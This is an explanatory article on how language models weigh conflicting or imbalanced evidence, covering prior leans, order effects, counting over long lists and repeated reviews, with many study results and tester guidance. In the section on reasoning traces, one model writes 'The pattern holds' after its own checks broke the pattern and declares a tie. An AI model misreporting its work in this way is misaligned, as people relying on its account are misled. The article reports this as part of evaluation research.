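Llama 4 Scout's average score ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 across industry sectors, and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.63 to 0.84. The averages for GPT-4.1 and Mistral-24B stayed between 0.32 and 0.48. A model that chose by coin toss each time would average about 0.25, so these lower scores are weaker evidence of a preference than they seem.

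Dropping the sign also means that the scores don't distinguish a preference for buying from a preference for selling. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, which means only that it answered more consistently about large companies. Lee and colleagues call this a preference for large companies, and suggest that models hold firmer views on companies that appear more often in their training data. But the score for large companies would be just as high if the model had always said "sell".

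Next, the researchers took the sector or size group that each model preferred most strongly and weighted the prompts against that preference. When a prompt contained only opposing arguments, the flip rate was close to 1.0 for every model. Including even one supporting argument made the flip rate fall sharply, although the opposing side was always larger. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest preferences, changed their answers least often. In one trial, the prompt gave one argument for buying the oil-services company Halliburton and two for selling. The model answered "buy" and described the outlook as positive overall, although the stated effects add up to a 5% fall.

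Another experiment kept the numbers equal and made the opposing arguments stronger. It set momentum investors, who expect a recent price trend to continue, against contrarians, who expect it to reverse. Each side's arguments supported buying half the time, so a general preference for buying couldn't affect the comparison. All six models leaned towards the contrarian side, four of them by a statistically significant margin.

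The researchers then raised the price change predicted by the opposing arguments by 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points. At the largest increase, the opposing arguments predicted a 15% move and the other side a 5% move the other way, yet most models flipped in under 60% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the weakest lean towards either style, flipped most often. Some of this resistance could be reasonable, since a 15% move is harder to believe than a 5% one.

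### A lean is not the same as ignoring the other side

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models show *confirmation bias*, meaning that they hold on to arguments that match their existing view and discount the rest. The flip rates are consistent with this, but they would look the same if the models simply leaned toward one answer.

The model that gave the kettle a probability of 0.80 lowers it to 0.24 after reading three complaints alone, so its verdict changes. If it also reads two positive reviews, the complaints lead by one instead of three, and the model ends at 0.63 and keeps its verdict. Over many such kettles, the flip rate would drop from 1 to 0, although the model gave every complaint its full weight.

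The study's own uncertainty measurements suggest that the opposing arguments did have an effect. The researchers calculated *entropy* from the probabilities a model assigned to "buy" and "sell". Entropy is 1 bit when the two are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. With balanced prompts, DeepSeek-V3 had very low entropy and GPT-4.1 had high entropy. With prompts weighted against each model's preference, DeepSeek-V3's entropy rose sharply and GPT-4.1's fell.

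A sideways shift is enough to explain the rise in DeepSeek-V3's entropy, which Lee and colleagues liken to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts their beliefs. In the kettle example, going from a balanced mix to 2:3 moves the favourable model from 0.80 to 0.63, which raises its entropy from 0.72 to 0.95 bits. The same change moves the neutral model from 0.50 to 0.30, and its entropy falls from 1 to 0.88 bits. If DeepSeek-V3 had disregarded the extra opposing arguments, its entropy should have stayed low.

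Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured the shift directly in a follow-up experiment, *Your AI, On a Dial*. They gave five open models four arguments at a time about the same 427 stocks, in mixes that ran from all "sell" to all "buy". They fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's answers, with one number for the curve's sideways position and another for its slope. They also changed a model's lean without touching the prompt, by adding a constant to the activity of one neuron, which is one of the many values the model computes internally. The table shows the three models that needed an adjustment.

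| Model | Crossing point before | Crossing point after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.35 | 0.02 | 1.81 | 1.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.32 | 0.04 | 2.08 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | −0.04 | 0.00 | 1.56 | 1.59 |

The crossing point is the curve's midpoint, and 0 stands for an even mix. If −1 stands for all "sell", Qwen3-8B originally reached its crossing point when only about a third of the arguments favoured buying. The adjustment moved the crossing points close to zero and changed the slopes by less than 10%. A model can therefore lean strongly towards one answer and still respond to the mix about as much as a neutral model. The curves average over hundreds of stocks, so they don't show how smoothly the answer changes for any single stock.

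In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of shift in an unrelated task. As they gave Llama-3.1-8B more example answers in the style of a particular personality, the probability that the model would answer in that style rose along an S-shaped curve. Changing the model's internal activity moved the curve left or right.

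### Remembered facts

A remembered fact can act as a prior view too. When passages contradicting GPT-4's remembered answer outnumbered those supporting it two to one, GPT-4 still kept its answer in half of the trials, which Xie and colleagues also call confirmation bias. The bias was stronger for well-known subjects. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 kept its answer on about 80% of the questions about the most popular subjects, perhaps because its training data had repeated those facts more often.

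A sideways shift doesn't fully explain these results. If opposing passages cancel out, a model should keep its answer equally often at 1:1 and 2:2. On PopQA, seven of the eight models kept it more often at 2:2, ChatGPT by 20 percentage points. The models may have given more weight to passages that agreed with their memory, which would be confirmation bias in the strict sense. But some of the added passages came from Wikipedia and others from ChatGPT, so the two sides may not have been equally convincing.

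Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied the mix within a single paragraph. They started with paragraphs that helped answer a question and had GPT-4 make some of the sentences false. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to science questions and school maths problems as the share of false sentences rises. The last column is for questions asked without a paragraph.

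| Model and subject | None false | 30% | 50% | 80% | All false | No paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 84.1 | 80.3 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 57.2 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o, science | 91.5 | 88.0 | 83.9 | 73.4 | 67.5 | 73.0 |
| GPT-3.5, maths | 95.1 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o, maths | 97.0 | 79.5 | 64.0 | 27.0 | 16.5 | 24.0 |

Kim and colleagues report that performance drops markedly only when no correct sentence is left. This fits GPT-3.5's results on science well: its accuracy fell by about 10 points as the share of false sentences rose to 80%, then by another 17 when no true sentences were left. But GPT-4o declined more evenly on science, and both models declined steadily on maths.

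The researchers attribute this to models favouring sentences that agree with their prior knowledge. The difference between science and maths fits that explanation. Both models could answer most of the science questions unaided, so the true sentences had support from memory even when there were few of them. The models could solve few of the maths problems, partly because the prompt asked for a short guess and left no room for working, so the true sentences there lacked that support.

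A simpler explanation, though, is that a single sentence in a science paragraph may contain the answer, while the false sentences around it needn't all support the same rival answer. In that case the model follows the true sentence because it is the only one that answers the question. A maths solution needs most of its steps, so every false one weakens it. A cleaner test would make all the false sentences support the same wrong answer.

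### When refusing to flip is reasonable

Prior knowledge is evidence, and a model that drops it whenever a few documents disagree will make mistakes. In 2024 a search engine's AI told people to put glue in pizza sauce because it relied on a joke in an online forum. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, use this case to argue against any fixed rule about whether to trust the documents or the model's memory. By Bayes' rule, the decision depends on how often each is right when they disagree and on any clues in the particular case.

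Thirteen methods answered questions whose supporting data could be made right or wrong. Each method's score was its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. With the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that mostly followed the data scored 64 to 72 when the data were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Methods that relied on the model's memory avoided such low scores when the data were wrong, but scored much lower than the others when the data were right.

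The same reasoning applies to a mix test. If a model's prior views on kettles are right 90% of the time, it starts with odds of 9 to 1 that its view is correct. With reviews that are 70% reliable, it should keep that view when the opposing side leads by one review, as in a 2:3 mix, or by two, and change it when the lead reaches three.

Defenders of the stock experiment can reply that the researchers stipulated that the arguments were equal. Gemini invented every event, so no model could have had information that made one 5% forecast more credible than another. A good opinion of Halliburton is not evidence for or against the accuracy of a made-up forecast of its profit margin.

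This reply is only partly convincing, because equal arguments don't imply equal starting odds. Shares in large companies have risen in most years, so "buy" could be a sensible default when the arguments balance. But the models' leans differ too much for all of them to be sensible. Park and colleagues kept the sign in their version of the preference score, so 1 means always "buy" and −1 means always "sell". With balanced arguments about the same 427 stocks, the five models ranged from −0.03 to 0.62.

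The wording of the prompt also matters. Lee and colleagues told the models to refer to the evidence in making a final investment decision, which leaves room for outside knowledge. Park and colleagues told them to pick the direction in which the evidence leans. Under that instruction, a prior view should not affect the answer, except perhaps in a tie. The flip rates in the original study are therefore good evidence that a model's prior view can decide close cases, but much weaker evidence that having one is an error.

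Lee and colleagues concede that their design has a further problem with reasoning models, which work through a question step by step before answering. Such a model may just add up the stated percentages and choose the larger total. A high flip rate would then reflect the model's arithmetic and reveal little about its prior view.

A model can't settle a balanced prompt by counting arguments, however, so its prior lean can still show. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1-14B, a reasoning model, was given two positive and two negative arguments about Exxon Mobil. It wrote that the two sides balanced, then chose "buy" because the company's recent earnings seemed solid.

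### Controls for a prior view

The most direct control is to ask the question without any items and record the answer. If the answer is a probability, the tester can convert it to log-odds and subtract it from the log-odds at every mix. The difference is the effect of the items. Lee and colleagues instead inferred each preference from balanced prompts. If Gemini's arguments for buying a stock were better written than its arguments for selling it, a model with no prior view of the company would have appeared to favor buying.

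Testers have to measure this baseline separately for each model. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) warns that the "memory answers" in Xie and colleagues' ConflictQA dataset reflect GPT-4's answers when they built it. Newer models may answer differently. The study therefore tested each model five times on every question without conflicting evidence, and kept only the questions that model answered accurately enough.

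A second control is to invent the subject, so that the model can't have a view of it. But unfamiliar material is harder to reason about. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and other numbers in 100 Wikipedia passages with invented ones, while keeping the structure of the text and the questions. All nine models tested did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements. A flatter response curve for an invented kettle could therefore mean that the reviews were harder for the model to use. Testing real and invented subjects with the same mixes would show how large this effect is.

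Removing a company's name doesn't necessarily remove the model's lean either. Park and colleagues replaced each name and ticker symbol with "[REDACTED]" and repeated the balanced prompts.

| Model | Lean with the name | Lean without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-24B | −0.03 | 0.65 |

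For Llama 4 Scout, the lean seems to have depended on knowing the company. Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-24B were neutral on average about named companies but leaned towards buying an anonymous one, so an invented subject can introduce a lean. Asking for fairness doesn't reliably remove a lean. When the researchers told Mistral-24B what earlier tests had found about its tendencies and asked it to weigh both sides evenly, it answered "buy" every time.

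The last control is to run every mix in both directions, 2:3 as well as 3:2. The average of the two resulting log-odds is the model's prior view, and half the difference between them is the effect of a lead of one review. In the kettle example, the favourable model ends at log-odds of 0.54 after 2:3 and 2.23 after 3:2. The average is 1.39, a probability of 0.80, and half the difference is 0.85, the correct weight for one review. For the doubting model, the average is −1.39 and half the difference is also 0.85.

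Testing both directions also separates a model's prior lean from majority dominance. If a model ignored the minority side completely, half the difference would be 2.54, the weight of three reviews, whatever its prior view. Lee and colleagues weighted their prompts only against each model's preference, so the favoured side was always the minority. We can't tell from their flip rates how the models would have treated a minority side they did not favour.

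This calculation assumes the positive and negative items are equally strong, which testers can check for each model. Igoe and colleagues showed models a supporting experimental result alone, then a constructed result that was equal and opposite, then both together. The effect of the pair should be the sum of the two separate effects. Turning on step-by-step reasoning brought models closer to that sum. One classifier clearly departed from it even though its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often its predictions came true.

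## The order of the inputs and how many the model reads

Running every mix in both directions separates a prior view from majority dominance only if a review has the same effect wherever it appears in the prompt. The target rules for the kettle don't depend on position, but when DeYoung and colleagues shuffled film reviews, they found that models are often sensitive to order.

The order of reviews can carry information when it reflects when they were written. If the manufacturer fixed a leak last spring, newer reviews deserve more weight. In that case each review should include its date, so that the model can tell which reviews are newer regardless of their order.

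### When position looks like weight

Suppose a tester always puts the three complaints last. The table shows what three imaginary models would answer if the target is the mean, 0.70.

| Model | Complaints last | Complaints first | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs every review equally | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Halves the weight of minority reviews and doubles that of the last three reviews | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
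| Weighs reviews equally but stops after seven | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

When the complaints come last, the discounting model's two faults cancel out and it looks perfectly fair. The model that stops after seven reviews never reaches the complaints, so it seems to show complete majority dominance, although it weights everything it reads equally. Averaging over all orders reveals the first model's discount and shows that the second has none. However, the average hides the early stop, which shows up only in how much the answers vary.

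### Two thousand items in seven orders

*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* tests fifteen models on this problem. Each prompt listed 2,000 short items and asked only which of two labels was more common. In one of the five tasks, the items were snippets of film reviews and the labels were positive and negative. The other four asked whether the answers to maths problems were mostly odd or even, whether texts named more people or more places, whether tweets mostly contained "the" once or more than once, and whether "java" more often meant a place or a programming language.

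The mix was always 1,100 items with one label and 900 with the other, and each label was the majority in some tests. The researchers kept only items that two of the models had classified correctly when shown one at a time, so single items should have been easy to classify. A model that misread one item in ten at random should still find the majority. It would count about 1,080 items with the majority label, with a standard deviation of 13, and the count would have to fall to 1,000 before the answer was wrong.

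The researchers arranged each set in seven orders. One was a random shuffle. Four grouped the items into blocks, with the majority items at the start, at the end, in the middle, or split between the two ends. The other two alternated the labels and put the 200 surplus majority items either in the middle or at the ends.

The table shows results for seven of the models. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy with its best order and its accuracy with its worst.

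| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gap | Runs without a usable answer (%) | Accuracy if those count as wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 40.0 | 1.1 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.8 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 75.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 72.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.0 | 91.1 | 28.1 | 45.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0 | 90.0 | 2.2 | 59.6 |
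| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 58.1 |

All fifteen models had gaps of at least 40 points, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest overall accuracy. Part of each gap is luck, because the researchers picked the best and worst orders after seeing the results, and each order except the random one had only 30 runs per model. Random guessing would produce a gap of roughly 25 points.

The direction of the errors is better evidence than the size of the gaps. Models were generally most accurate with the majority side first, and more than half did worst with it in the middle. On the tasks with film reviews and names, the small Qwen3-4B was right every time when the majority came first and almost never when it came last, so a test that always put the majority first would have found no errors. With the majority last, the model chose the side with 900 items over the side with 1,100 because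 the 900 came earlier, which is the opposite of majority dominance.

The effect also appeared in smaller sets, down to 100 items, and in mixes of 60:40, 70:30 and 90:10, although the researchers used only one selection of items for each combination. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when the majority items came first, but when they came in the middle or at the end, it generally fell as the sets grew and as the mix came closer to even.

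Changing the prompt didn't reliably help. The researchers tried three variants on three models: a reminder that no subset of the items was enough, advice to count in batches and add up the totals, and a two-stage method in which the model first wrote its own instructions. Gaps of 43 to 74 points remained. Accuracy fell in all three models with the two-stage method. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote 270 sets of instructions, all of which required only the final answer and ruled out any working.

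The main accuracy figures leave out runs without a usable answer, which can make them misleading. Many of these runs hit the limit of 20,000 output tokens (words or parts of words). MiniMax M2.7 gave no usable answer in 95% of its runs, so its gap of 100 points comes from only about 13 of 270 runs. When unusable answers count as wrong, three of the fifteen models have gaps below 40 points. Missing answers don't explain the effect in general, though. Raising the limit to 100,000 tokens cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's unusable answers from 34% to 1%, but its gap only fell from 62 to 50 points.

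### Unread items and discounted items

A model can neglect a complaint by failing to take it into account at all or by giving it too little weight. Only the second is the kind of majority dominance that worries most testers. The two problems also need different remedies. Splitting 2,000 reviews into batches may help a model that stops reading early, but it won't help one that gives complaints too little weight within every batch.

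A reasoning model's written working, called its *trace*, gives some idea of which items it used. The researchers read all 222 traces in which four such models reached a wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model mainly mentioned consecutive items from the start and typically stopped within the first 200, although the prompt included an instruction to classify every item. In one trace, for a set with 550 people at the start and another 550 at the end, gpt-oss-120b listed the first 550 people, identified item 551 as a place, and treated the remaining 1,450 items as places too.

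In another trace, a model read items that had no effect on its answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved the first 40 maths problems, found that the answers alternated between even and odd, and then checked only every fiftieth problem. Four checks in a row broke the pattern. It then solved three consecutive problems, whose answers were all even and so also broke the pattern, but it wrote "The pattern holds" and declared a tie.

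Traces are imperfect evidence because they can omit items that influenced the answer and mention items that didn't. Unread items also can't explain every error. With the higher token limit, 117 of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's traces mentioned all 2,000 items, but 22% of the answers that followed them were still wrong. In sets of 100 items, the four models' traces mentioned nearly every item, but order still affected accuracy across the larger group of models.

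For three models, the researchers also estimated how strongly the final choice depended on each item, by calculating how small changes in the model's internal representation of that item would affect the choice. In all three, much of the middle of the list had below-average influence. Qwen3-4B depended most on the start of the list, and the two Gemma models depended most on the end. This measure shows how much an item mattered but not which label it favoured, so it can't detect whether a model gives too little weight to the evidence for one label.

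A more direct check is to have the model label every item before it gives a total. In an earlier study, *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, the same team (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) used this check to separate wrong labels from wrong totals. In the main experiment, sixteen models had to give exact results, such as the number of positive film reviews. Their success rate fell slightly up to about 100 items, fell noticeably above 200, and was below 20% at 2,000. The number of items mattered more than the length of the prompt.

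Chen and colleagues also shuffled some of the sets twice and found that order had little effect. This seems to contradict the later study, but random shuffles spread both sides evenly through the list, so even a model that reads very little sees a fair sample. A model that counted only the first 200 items of a 1,100:900 set would find the right majority about 92% of the time if the set were shuffled, but never if all the minority items came first.

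The test that adds one complaint to a mostly favourable mix and to a mostly critical one can also distinguish position effects from discounting, if the tester places the complaint at the start, middle and end of each mix. If the complaint's effect changes with its position, the model is sensitive to order. If the complaint has less effect in the mostly favourable mix at every position, the model is discounting the smaller side.

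### One dissenting record, oldest or newest

A model may favour the end of a short list even if other models favour the start of a long one. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) studied groups of models that try to agree on a made-up word. In one experiment, they showed two Qwen2.5 models a record of the words that partners had chosen, listed from oldest to newest. All the entries but one showed the same word, and the researchers varied only the position of the dissenting entry. The table shows how often the dissenting word became the model's top choice. Each percentage is based on 900 prompts.

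| Position of the dissenting entry | 14B model, 2:1 | 32B model, 2:1 | 14B model, 4:1 | 32B model, 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Newest | 91.6% | 25.0% | 68.6% | 2.7% |
| Rise in the word's average probability from oldest to newest | 0.903 | 0.276 | 0.677 | 0.038 |

When the dissenting entry comes first, both models appear to follow the majority strictly. When it comes last, the 14-billion-parameter model usually follows it over two opposing entries, and even over four. Saab and Abdallah estimated that in records of three entries, the newest had about 3.4 times the weight of the oldest in the 14B model and 1.5 times in the 32B model. Even the 32B model chose the minority's word in 82.1% of prompts when the two dissenting entries came last in a 3:2 record.

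Some preference for the newest entry makes sense in this game, because partners change their words and their latest choice may be the best guide to the next one. That reason doesn't apply to kettle reviews in no particular order. Even in the game, the smaller model's near-certainty after a single entry is hard to justify.

These results show that a simple correction cannot assume models always favour the start or always the end. The same problem affects written summaries. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal in which grouping tweets by dialect could make a summary favour whichever group came first.

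### Finding the majority in a list of letters

Models from 2023 and 2024 did well on a much simpler version of the majority task. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave ten models lists of the letters k and z and asked for the more frequent one. When the share of k's could be anything from 0 to 1, the models were right 94% to 99% of the time. When it was between 0.4 and 0.6, they were right about 72% to 95% of the time. In that range, most did only slightly worse with 501 letters than with 51, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 83% to 93%.

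Letters are easier to count than reviews because the model doesn't have to interpret them first. A review can also be dozens of words long, so a list of 500 reviews is far longer than a list of 500 letters.

A model can score well on such lists without reading all the letters. In a well-shuffled list of 201 letters, a model that counted only the first 51 would be right about 95% of the time on the easier version and 77% on the harder one. Three of the ten models scored below 77% on the harder version at that length. De Marzo and colleagues didn't compare different orders of the same list, so the effect of position is unknown.

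A model can also identify the majority without following it closely. In their main experiment, the researchers presented the letters as friends' opinions and asked the model which it wanted to support. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku could usually find the more common letter, but here they followed the majority only weakly. Neither opinion was correct, so this wasn't a mistake.

### How many orders to run

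The number of random orders a test needs depends on how much the answer varies between them. If the answers have a standard deviation of s, their average over n random orders has a standard error of

s / √n.

For the imaginary model that stops after seven reviews, s is 0.10. Ten orders give a standard error of about 0.03, and 25 give 0.02. Comparing two mixes takes more orders, because both averages are uncertain. With 32 orders for each mix, a difference of 0.05 would be twice its standard error. Labels can vary more. If the verdict is "positive" in half of the orders, s is 0.5, and it takes 100 orders to get a standard error of 0.05.

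These figures apply to averages, and random orders are a poor way to find the worst case. All three complaints come last in one of every 120 possible arrangements of positive and negative reviews. Ten random orders have an 8% chance of including that arrangement, and a 95% chance requires about 360. Testers should therefore add orders that group each side's reviews together at the start, in the middle and at the end.

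For a short list, rotation is an efficient alternative to random shuffling. With a list of ten reviews, repeatedly moving the first review to the end produces ten orders in which every review occupies every position once. But reviews mostly keep the same neighbours, so it is safer to rotate several different shuffles.

Experiments with multiple-choice questions show that testing a model with the answer options in random order can miss much of the effect of order on its accuracy. In *Set-LLM* (2025), a version of the small model Gemma 2B trained for the task answered 55.2% of a set of science questions correctly with the options in random order, but only 23.7% with orders chosen to mislead it. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) found that when testers use only a few random orders, worst-case accuracy and the rate of changed answers vary considerably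 depending on which orders they use.

It takes more than one score to describe how results vary across orders. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports average accuracy over all orders, the share of questions that a model gets right in every order, and the share on which its answer never changes. The share right in every order depends on how many orders the tester ran. If a model gives the correct verdict on a question in 95% of random orders, it has a 60% chance of being right in all of ten orders and only an 8% chance of being right in all of fifty.

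A model can also largely stop favouring particular answer positions and still change its answers about as often. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a Llama model changed its answer 54.7% of the time under one way of asking and 53.3% under another, while a measure of how unevenly it treated the answer positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81.

It also helps to compare the effect of order with the effect of choosing different reviews. *Order Matters* (2025) does this for the worked examples in a prompt, calculating the standard deviation of accuracy across orders of the same examples and then across different sets of examples. For most of the fifteen models, order had nearly as large an effect as selection. If the same is true of kettle reviews, a tester who draws many samples but shows each in only one order will often mistake an effect of order for an effect of content.

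A full report on the model that stops after seven reviews would give its average answer (0.70), the standard deviation (0.10), and the number of orders averaged. It would also give the model's answers when the complaints come last (1.00) and when they come first (0.57).

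## Counts, proportions and repeated evidence

Averaging over several orders removes the effect of position, but changing the mix can still simultaneously alter how many reviews the model reads, what share of them are positive, and how many buyers they come from. Kettles with 18:8 and 9:4 mixes both have 69% positive reviews, but the first has twice as many reviews. Neither mix shows whether each review came from a different buyer.

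### Two groups with the same positive rate

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used these same counts to compare models with people in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. They wrote 39 statements about animals in two groups and shuffled them. The larger group had 18 statements about good behaviour and 8 about bad, and the smaller group had 9 and 4. In one statement a squirrel shares its winter nuts with an elderly turtle, and in another a monkey throws a stone at a barking dog. After reading all the statements, the model or person chose which group to recruit a teammate from.

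Nine models answered 100 times each and chose the smaller group 15% of the time on average, compared with 46% for 99 people. The models ranged from 4% for GPT-3.5 to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, and the newest, GPT-5.2 from December 2025, chose it 12% of the time. In a similar task about which of two companies' shares to buy, with mixes of 16:8 and 8:4, the difference was smaller, at 31% for the models and 40% for people.

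Mai and colleagues treat 50% as the neutral result because the groups have equal positive rates. By that standard, most of the models wrongly associated good behaviour with whichever group they had read more about. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effect, but they still chose the smaller group of animals 20 percentage points less often than people did.

The researchers also ran three control conditions on four of the models. The table shows how often each model chose the group with the 9:4 mix.

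| Mix of the other group | How the other group differs | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:8 (main test) | More statements | 5% | 12% | 17% | 32% |
| 9:4 | No difference in counts | 37% | 41% | 52% | 48% |
| 16:8 | More statements, lower positive rate | 22% | 31% | 28% | 35% |
| 7:6 | Lower positive rate | 70% | 71% | 80% | 61% |

In the equal-volume control, where both groups had a 9:4 mix, GPT-4o chose one of them only 37% of the time, so something other than the counts influenced it, perhaps the group's label or the particular deeds. That control is therefore a better baseline than 50% for measuring the effect of extra statements. The extra statements lowered the four models' rates by 16 to 35 points relative to the control. In the share-buying task, GPT-5.2 chose the smaller company 43% of the time both with equal volumes and in the main test,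 so the extra statements had no visible effect.

The 7:6 control shows that the models can use the positive rate when both groups have the same number of statements. The 16:8 control is the strongest evidence that the number of statements can override the rate. The larger group's rate is slightly lower, 67% against 69%, but all four models still chose that group most of the time.

### Is 50% the right baseline?

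The two groups tie only if the target rule is the mean. But the prompt asks about a future teammate, which makes the statements a sample from which to estimate how the group behaves in general. With its one imaginary statement of each kind, the uniform-prior rule gives

19/28 = 0.679 for the larger group and 10/15 = 0.667 for the smaller one.

Mai and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it changes what their main result means. A reader who always picked the group with the higher expected rate would choose the smaller group 0% of the time without making a mistake. The rule for a yes-or-no fact also favours the larger group, because positive statements outnumber negative ones by ten there and by only five in the smaller group.

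Psychologists have argued about the same point. The 18:8 and 9:4 counts come from a 1976 experiment by David Hamilton and Robert Gifford, in which people associated the rarer kind of behaviour with the smaller group. Researchers call this an *illusory correlation* and have often attributed it to selective processing or an illogical shortcut (Bott, Kellen and Klauer, 2021).

Costello (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, argues that the inference is correct. His simulation picks a true rate at random between 0 and 1, draws a sample from it, and repeats this 10,000 times. It then averages the true rates that produced each kind of sample. The average was 0.72 for samples with 12 positives out of 16, and 0.67 for samples with 3 out of 4. Both samples are 75% positive, but the smaller one is weaker evidence of a rate far from one half.

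The argument explains the direction of the human bias better than its size. In Hamilton and Gifford's data, people's answers corresponded to positive rates of 0.66 for the larger group and 0.56 for the smaller one. That difference is about eight times what the uniform-prior rule produces. Costello's full model adds random noise to people's reasoning.

The uniform prior is also open to question, since it treats a group as equally likely to behave well 10% of the time or 90% of the time. Suppose a reader expects most behaviour to be good and starts with ten imaginary statements for each group, nine of them positive. The estimates become 27/36 = 0.75 for the larger group and 18/23 = 0.78 for the smaller one, so the smaller group is now the better choice. In general, the estimate for the group with less evidence stays closer to the reader's prior expectation. This helps the smaller group if that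 expectation is above the observed 69% and hurts it if it is below.

The choice matters little in any case. Under the uniform prior, there is only a 52% chance that the larger group's true rate is higher, and choosing by coin toss would lower the expected rate by just 0.006. The people who chose the smaller group 46% of the time therefore didn't reason noticeably better or worse than the models.

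The 16:8 control has a similar weakness. The expected rates are 17/26 = 0.654 for the larger group and 0.667 for the smaller one, a difference of only 0.013. The models' preference for the larger group is a mistake under the uniform prior, but a slightly different prior would justify it. If the prior is equivalent to ten imaginary statements, five good and five bad, the larger group leads by 0.618 to 0.609. A mild preference for the group one knows more about would also be enough to justify the models' choice.

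A clearer test would compare 14:12 with 9:4. The 14:12 group would have the same positive rate as the 7:6 group, 54%, but twice as many statements. Its expected rate would be 0.536, compared with 0.667 for 9:4. All four models usually preferred 9:4 to 7:6, so if they preferred 14:12 to 9:4, the number of statements would clearly have overridden the rate.

The doubt about the baseline also affects the remedy Mai and colleagues tried. By adjusting the internal activity of three open models, they raised the smaller group's share of choices by 18 to 29 percentage points. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, the share rose from 28% to 57%. This is closer to 50%, but it isn't an improvement under the uniform prior.

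### Five copies of one review

Each statement in the animal task was about a different animal, so every added statement was also a separate observation. On the web, several reviews often repeat the same observation. Suppose a model reads seven reviews of a kettle, five positive and two negative. The positive reviews appear on five shopping sites, but one buyer wrote the original and the other four sites copied it. Two other buyers wrote the negative reviews.

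If buyers are right 70% of the time, the original positive review multiplies the odds that the kettle is good by 2.33. A site that copies every review will copy this one whether or not the kettle is good, so the copies leave the odds unchanged. Five separate positive reviews would raise even odds to 69 to 1, while one review and four copies raise them only to 2.33 to 1.

| Target rule | Seven separate reviews (5:2) | Three separate buyers (1:2) |
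|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | positive | negative |
| Rate from a uniform prior | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Yes-or-no fact, items 70% reliable | 0.93 | 0.30 |

Removing the copies reverses the verdict under every rule. The correct verdict on this kettle is "bad", but a tester who calculated the target from the 5:2 mix would mark that answer wrong.

A model that calls the kettle good may have given both complaints their full weight but counted the positive review five times. Its answer can look the same as if it had underweighted the complaints. In the case of repeated counting, the model needs to identify the copies and count the review only once, so telling it to pay more attention to the minority would be the wrong remedy.

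Copies sometimes carry information. If a site's editors test a product before they republish praise for it, their decision to publish is a separate piece of evidence. The tester therefore has to explain in the prompt how the copies came about, or they can't be sure that the copies should get no weight.

### Reports that partly overlap

Many reports are only partly independent. Two journalists may have interviewed the same engineer, for example, and each may have misheard something different. Shao and colleagues included this kind of overlap by giving the model six reports in each prompt, three from each of two sources. They kept the reliability of each report at 65% and varied δ, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. The reports' errors are independent at δ = 0, while at δ = 1 the three reports from a source are always right or wrong together, so the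 second and third add no information.

If r is the reliability of one report, two agreeing reports from the same source multiply the odds by

(r² + δr(1 − r)) / ((1 − r)² + δr(1 − r)).

The numerator is the probability that both reports are right, and the denominator is the probability that both are wrong. With r = 0.65, the ratio falls from 3.45 at δ = 0 to 2.57 at δ = 0.3. At δ = 1 it is 1.86, the same as for a single report.

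The table shows how much agreeing reports from one source should count on the log-odds scale, where one independent report counts as 1. The last column gives the weight that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave to all three.

| δ | Second report adds | Third report adds | Correct weight of all three | Weight given by Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
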